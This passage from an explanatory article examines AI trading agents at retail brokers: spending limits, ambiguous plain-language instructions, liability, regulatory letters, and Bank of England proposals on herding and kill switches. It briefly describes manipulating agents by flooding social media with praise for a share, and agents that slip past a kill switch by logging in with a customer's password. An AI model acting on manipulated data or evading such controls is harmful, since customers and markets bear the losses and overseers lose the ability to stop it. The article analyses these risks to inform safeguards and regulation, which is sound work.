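Roberts also mentions a limit on how much a Robinhood agent can trade at a time. Robinhood's announcement refers to "limits you set" but describes only the separate account and the approvals. It is unclear whether Robinhood's software enforces a maximum trade size or the agent is only instructed to stay within one.

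The separate account is a good safeguard. An agent that can trade only $1,250 can't lose the customer's retirement savings, even if the model behaves unexpectedly. It's also better than giving an agent the password to an ordinary account. But the protection depends on how much the customer deposits, and it weakens if the customer borrows. The employee terms warned that an agentic account with a margin loan could lose more than the customer had put in. The separate account also doesn't protect privacy, because an outside agent can read the customer's other accounts and pass the data to its provider.

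If the account balance is the only limit, one bad trade can also use all the money. Coinbase compares its spending limit to a gift card. With $1,250 in the account and limits of $100 a trade and $300 a month, a misread instruction could put $100 at risk at once and $300 before the month ended. Without either limit, it could put the whole $1,250 into one cryptocurrency. In February 2026, an AI agent known as Lobstar Wilde unintentionally transferred cryptocurrency in a payment that a cap on single payments could have stopped. Robinhood evidently can build such controls, since the credit card it launched alongside Agentic Trading had a spending limit and optional approval of each purchase from the first day.

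Public's approach shows that "approval" can mean two things. A customer who approves a strategy before it starts has agreed to a mandate, and the agent's later trades are limited execution, whereas a customer who approves every order is still taking advice. Composer also needs no approval of individual trades, but the customer has seen the exact rules, so Composer's next trade is far easier to predict.

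### Instructions in plain language

Robinhood gives the example of an instruction to buy $100 of a share "every time the price decreases 2% or more in 1 day". If the share closed at $50 yesterday and trades at $48.90 from 10 a.m. until the market closes at 4 p.m., the price has fallen 2.2%, and a person would probably expect one purchase. But an agent that checks every minute and treats each check as a new occasion would buy $100 of shares every minute, for a total of $36,000 by the close. An account with $1,250 could fund only twelve of those purchases.

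A check every minute is plausible because the employee terms allowed automated tasks to run that often. A programmer writing the same rule in code would have to decide whether it could trigger twice in a day, and could test that the code behaved as intended. A language model also has to interpret the rule one way or the other, but the customer may not find out which until the notifications arrive. Adding "at most once a day" removes this ambiguity, but leaves open whether the 2% is measured from yesterday's close or today's high.

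An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms and advisers, describes a more serious case. An executive tells an agent to keep shares in the employer below 25% of a portfolio. The portfolio is worth £1 million and includes £250,000 of those shares, so it is at the limit. The executive then moves £200,000 of cash to an account that the agent doesn't count, which raises the shares to 31.25% of the remaining £800,000. The agent has to sell about £50,000 of the shares if the proceeds stay in the portfolio, or about £67,000 if the proceeds leave it.

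The instruction hasn't changed, and the executive may have moved the cash to pay for a house. But suppose the executive knows that next week's results will be bad and moves the cash to trigger the sale. If the shares then drop 20%, selling £50,000 of them beforehand avoids a £10,000 loss. Mondaq warns that this may amount to insider dealing under UK law, even though the executive never typed "sell". The problem predates AI, since a fixed formula could be abused in the same way.

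The rule also depends on what counts as the portfolio. If the agent included the account that received the cash, the employer's shares would still be 25% of £1 million and the agent would have no reason to sell. On Robinhood, an agent can read all of a customer's accounts but sell only what is in one of them. An agent told to limit employer shares might find too many in the main account and be unable to sell them.

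Mondaq contrasts the 25% rule with an instruction to manage the executive's exposure to the employer "prudently", taking account of tax, the need for cash and other investments. After the same transfer, one agent might sell £50,000 of shares, another might sell £150,000 on the grounds that 12.5% is a safer share for one company, and a third might wait until the next tax year. Each choice could be defensible, and a reviewer would struggle to prove that any of the agents had broken the mandate.

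An agent following the broad instruction might notice that the cash had only moved to another account and decide not to sell, whereas the 25% rule forces a pointless and possibly taxable sale. However, the executive can influence the agent's judgement in many more ways than by moving cash, such as by mentioning a future expense or changing what the agent may read.

This matters legally because UK law gives some protection to trades that fulfil an obligation made before the person had inside information. According to Mondaq, a standing instruction to an agent probably would not qualify if the employee can change or withdraw it at any time. US law is more permissive about trading plans. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, an insider can use a fixed formula, or leave decisions to someone who has no inside information, provided the insider keeps no influence over the trades. An agent could fail that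 test without anyone intending it, for example if it shares memory with the assistant an executive uses to read board papers.

Customers can keep the convenience of plain language by using it only to write the rule. The model could turn "prudently" into a proposed rule such as "if employer shares exceed 27% across these three accounts, sell down to 25%, at most £60,000 a month". The customer would correct and approve it, and ordinary software would carry it out. Composer's design is close to this. The customer gives up the model's judgement in situations the rule doesn't cover, so the software should stop and ask the customer when one arises.

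### How language-model agents fail

The simplest errors are misreadings. If a customer asks for $200 of a share that costs $12 and the agent orders 200 shares, the bill is $2,400, twelve times the intended amount. The Citigroup trader made the same kind of mistake in 2022. A limit of $500 per trade would stop the order even if no one knew why the model had made it.

Finder cites an academic review which documents that trading agents built on language models can hallucinate, or state invented facts, and are vulnerable to manipulated or unverified data. This vulnerability could get worse as agents gain more sources. Robinhood lets customers add data services to their agents, including one that tracks which shares people discuss on social media. Someone who owns an obscure share could flood social media with praise for it and wait for agents to buy. People fall for such schemes too, but an agent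 can react within minutes, at night and without consulting anyone.

Language models' failure to correct portfolio drift and their disagreements in the simulated fund run are also relevant to retail agents, but neither result shows how often a current agent gets real orders wrong. A broker or a careful customer could measure this before risking any money, since Robinhood's tools include one that only simulates an order. They could give the agent the same account and instruction 100 times and count the wrong orders. Two errors in 100 runs would mean about five a year for an agent that trades once every trading day. A test with no errors would not prove the agent reliable, because an agent that errs 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of completing 100 runs without a mistake and would still make seven or eight errors a year. Each new version of the model would need the same test,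 because the supplier's changes can alter how the agent responds to the same instruction.

### Who bears the losses

Under Robinhood's terms, customers assume all risk for their agents' orders, and Robinhood accepts no responsibility for losses from the agents' decisions. Robinhood says it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. It also warns that agents may be hard to stop in real time, yet leaves customers responsible for checking that the agents work as intended.

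According to Roberts, Robinhood argues that hosting an agent isn't financial advice and that acting on an agent's suggestion is like asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is reasonable when the customer reads a suggestion and then decides, but it fits badly when the agent can trade without the customer's approval, which a friend can't do. The argument is also weaker for agents in Robinhood's own app than for outside agents, because Robinhood supplies the in-app agents' tools, built-in skills and market connection, according to the employee terms. Another company supplies the language model.

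An error could come from an ambiguous instruction by the customer, a model that misreads a clear instruction, or a wrong price returned by Robinhood's tool. It would be fair for the customer to pay for an ambiguous instruction, but the case for making them pay for a wrong price is much weaker. The general disclaimers don't distinguish between these errors. Robinhood offers to compare what a customer asked for with what the agent did and to help resolve disputes, but it promises no compensation. It's unclear how its staff would see an instruction that the customer typed into another company's app.

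Robinhood also runs a managed service, Robinhood Strategies, through a registered investment adviser that has the same fiduciary duty to clients as Betterment. A customer could therefore use two Robinhood products to hold the same mix of 80% in one fund and 20% in another, but have an adviser's legal protection with only one product.

The brokers mainly argue that agents widen access. Tenev describes the agents as tools "once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms", and told CNBC that they would eventually be able to do everything on the platform that a person can. Automatic execution can help people who would otherwise put off rebalancing, but only if the trades are sensible, which isn't guaranteed when a model picks shares from the news.

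Costs matter more in small accounts. Most of the extra data services cost about $10 a month, or $120 a year, which is 9.6% of a $1,250 account. To cover one such service, the agent's annual return would have to exceed that of the customer's alternative by 9.6 percentage points. The most expensive service, at $30 a month, would take 29% of the account a year. Customers who use the in-app agents also pay for model use, although Robinhood is offering one OpenAI model free until the end of 2026.

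Robinhood makes more money when its customers trade more. It charges no commission on shares, but trading firms pay it for customers' orders, and The Information reports that trading activity brought in most of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. The firms pay more for orders they expect to profit from, so Robinhood might earn less per order from agents that learned to trade well. Regulators could compare the payments for agents' orders with those for other customers' orders. Higher payments for agents' orders would be a sign that trading firms found the agents easy to profit from.

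### The response of US regulators

On 23 June 2026, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman, sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter containing 13 questions. *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes their concern about "investor protection, broker-dealer responsibilities, market integrity, and the accountability of AI developers".

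According to Finder, the letter asks when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or an adviser, and whether existing rules can apply at all. The members suspect that calling the agents third-party tools lets platforms avoid the duties that normally protect investors. They also worry that agents trained on similar data could all make the same trades. The letter urges the SEC to revisit its withdrawn proposal on predictive data analytics.

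The members asked for an answer by 31 July, and no answer appears to be public. A letter from the minority party can't force the SEC to act, but the members raise a good question about registration. If choosing investments for a paying customer makes a person an adviser, it is hard to see why the same service should be exempt when a language model performs it. But it is difficult to decide who the adviser would be, since the broker, the model's developer and the customer all influence the result.

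FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, listed agents that act without human validation among the emerging risks in its 2026 oversight report, according to Finder. Its advice that member firms manage this risk applies most naturally to a broker that uses an agent for its own work. Robinhood treats outside agents as belonging to its customers, so FINRA would need to clarify whether a broker must also supervise an agent that it only allows onto its platform.

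The CFTC regulates futures, and its chair also raised questions about agents in October 2026. Webull, another retail broker, already lets agents trade futures and event contracts. A futures position can lose more than the customer first paid in, so the balance of a separate account is a weaker limit on losses than it is for shares.

The Market Access Rule covers part of the problem by requiring a broker that sends orders to an exchange to check them first, whether a person or software wrote them. But brokers set those checks to catch orders that threaten the firm or the market, which a foolish $1,250 order does not. Regulators could close much of this gap without deciding who the adviser is, by requiring any broker that allows AI agents to offer hard limits on trade size, the total traded per day and losses, all on by default. Customers could choose to raise the limits, as they can now turn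 off approvals.

### The Bank of England on herding and kill switches

The Bank of England considers it unrealistic to have a person approve everything an agent does. An agent that trades once a minute would need 390 approvals in a normal US trading day, far more than a customer could check properly. Approval remains practical for an agent that trades twice a month, and it would be a pity if regulators dropped it in such cases. For faster agents, approval could be limited to changes in the mandate and unusually large trades.

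The Bank is also working on herding, in which many agents make the same trade at about the same time. Agents can herd without colluding if they use similar models and data. Robinhood's customers choose from a short list of models for their in-app agents, and many are likely to choose a free one. Those customers can also subscribe to the same few data services.

Retail agents are still too small to move the whole market. If Robinhood's agents put their full $250 million into one large company that trades $1 billion a day, their orders would equal a quarter of a day's trading. Small companies are more exposed. One of Robinhood's sample instructions is to build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". If agents put just 1% of their money, or $2.5 million, into a company that trades $5 million a day, their orders would equal half a day's trading. Customers who bought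 last would pay the highest prices, and the agents might all try to sell on the same bad news.

That calculation covers one broker in the autumn of 2026, and the number of customers nearly tripled between early July and the latest count. A regulator that waited for a dangerous total would have little time to act. Regulators could cheaply start now by collecting agents' combined orders, broken down by share and by model. Brokers that require separate agentic accounts can already tell which orders came from agents.

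The Bank has also raised the idea of market-wide kill switches, which would stop agents at many firms at once. Unlike a circuit breaker, such a switch could act before prices moved and affect only the agents. It would be most useful if a popular model had a fault, for instance if an update made thousands of agents confuse dollars with shares.

One objection to stopping every agent is that it would remove buyers, including agents that customers had told to buy after a fall, as trading firms' automatic pauses did in the flash crash of 2010. A complete stop could also trap a customer with half of a hedge. A switch that let agents close old positions but not open new ones would avoid trapping customers, but in a falling market it would allow sales and block purchases.

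People might also try to trade before the switch took effect. China's 2016 rule seems to have caused such a rush, and an agent that monitors the news would detect an approaching threshold as quickly as anyone. The switch could fail or be misused by someone who gained control of it, and a false alarm could stop every agent at once. The switch would also miss agents that log in to an ordinary account with a customer's password, because their orders look like the customer's own.

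These objections are strong against a single switch for all agents but weaker against a switch for one model or supplier, which would leave other agents and human traders in the market. Each broker would need to record which model produced each order and be able to block that model within seconds. It would also need to cancel the model's waiting orders, which the pause button in Robinhood's employee test did not do, and tell customers immediately that nobody was managing their positions.
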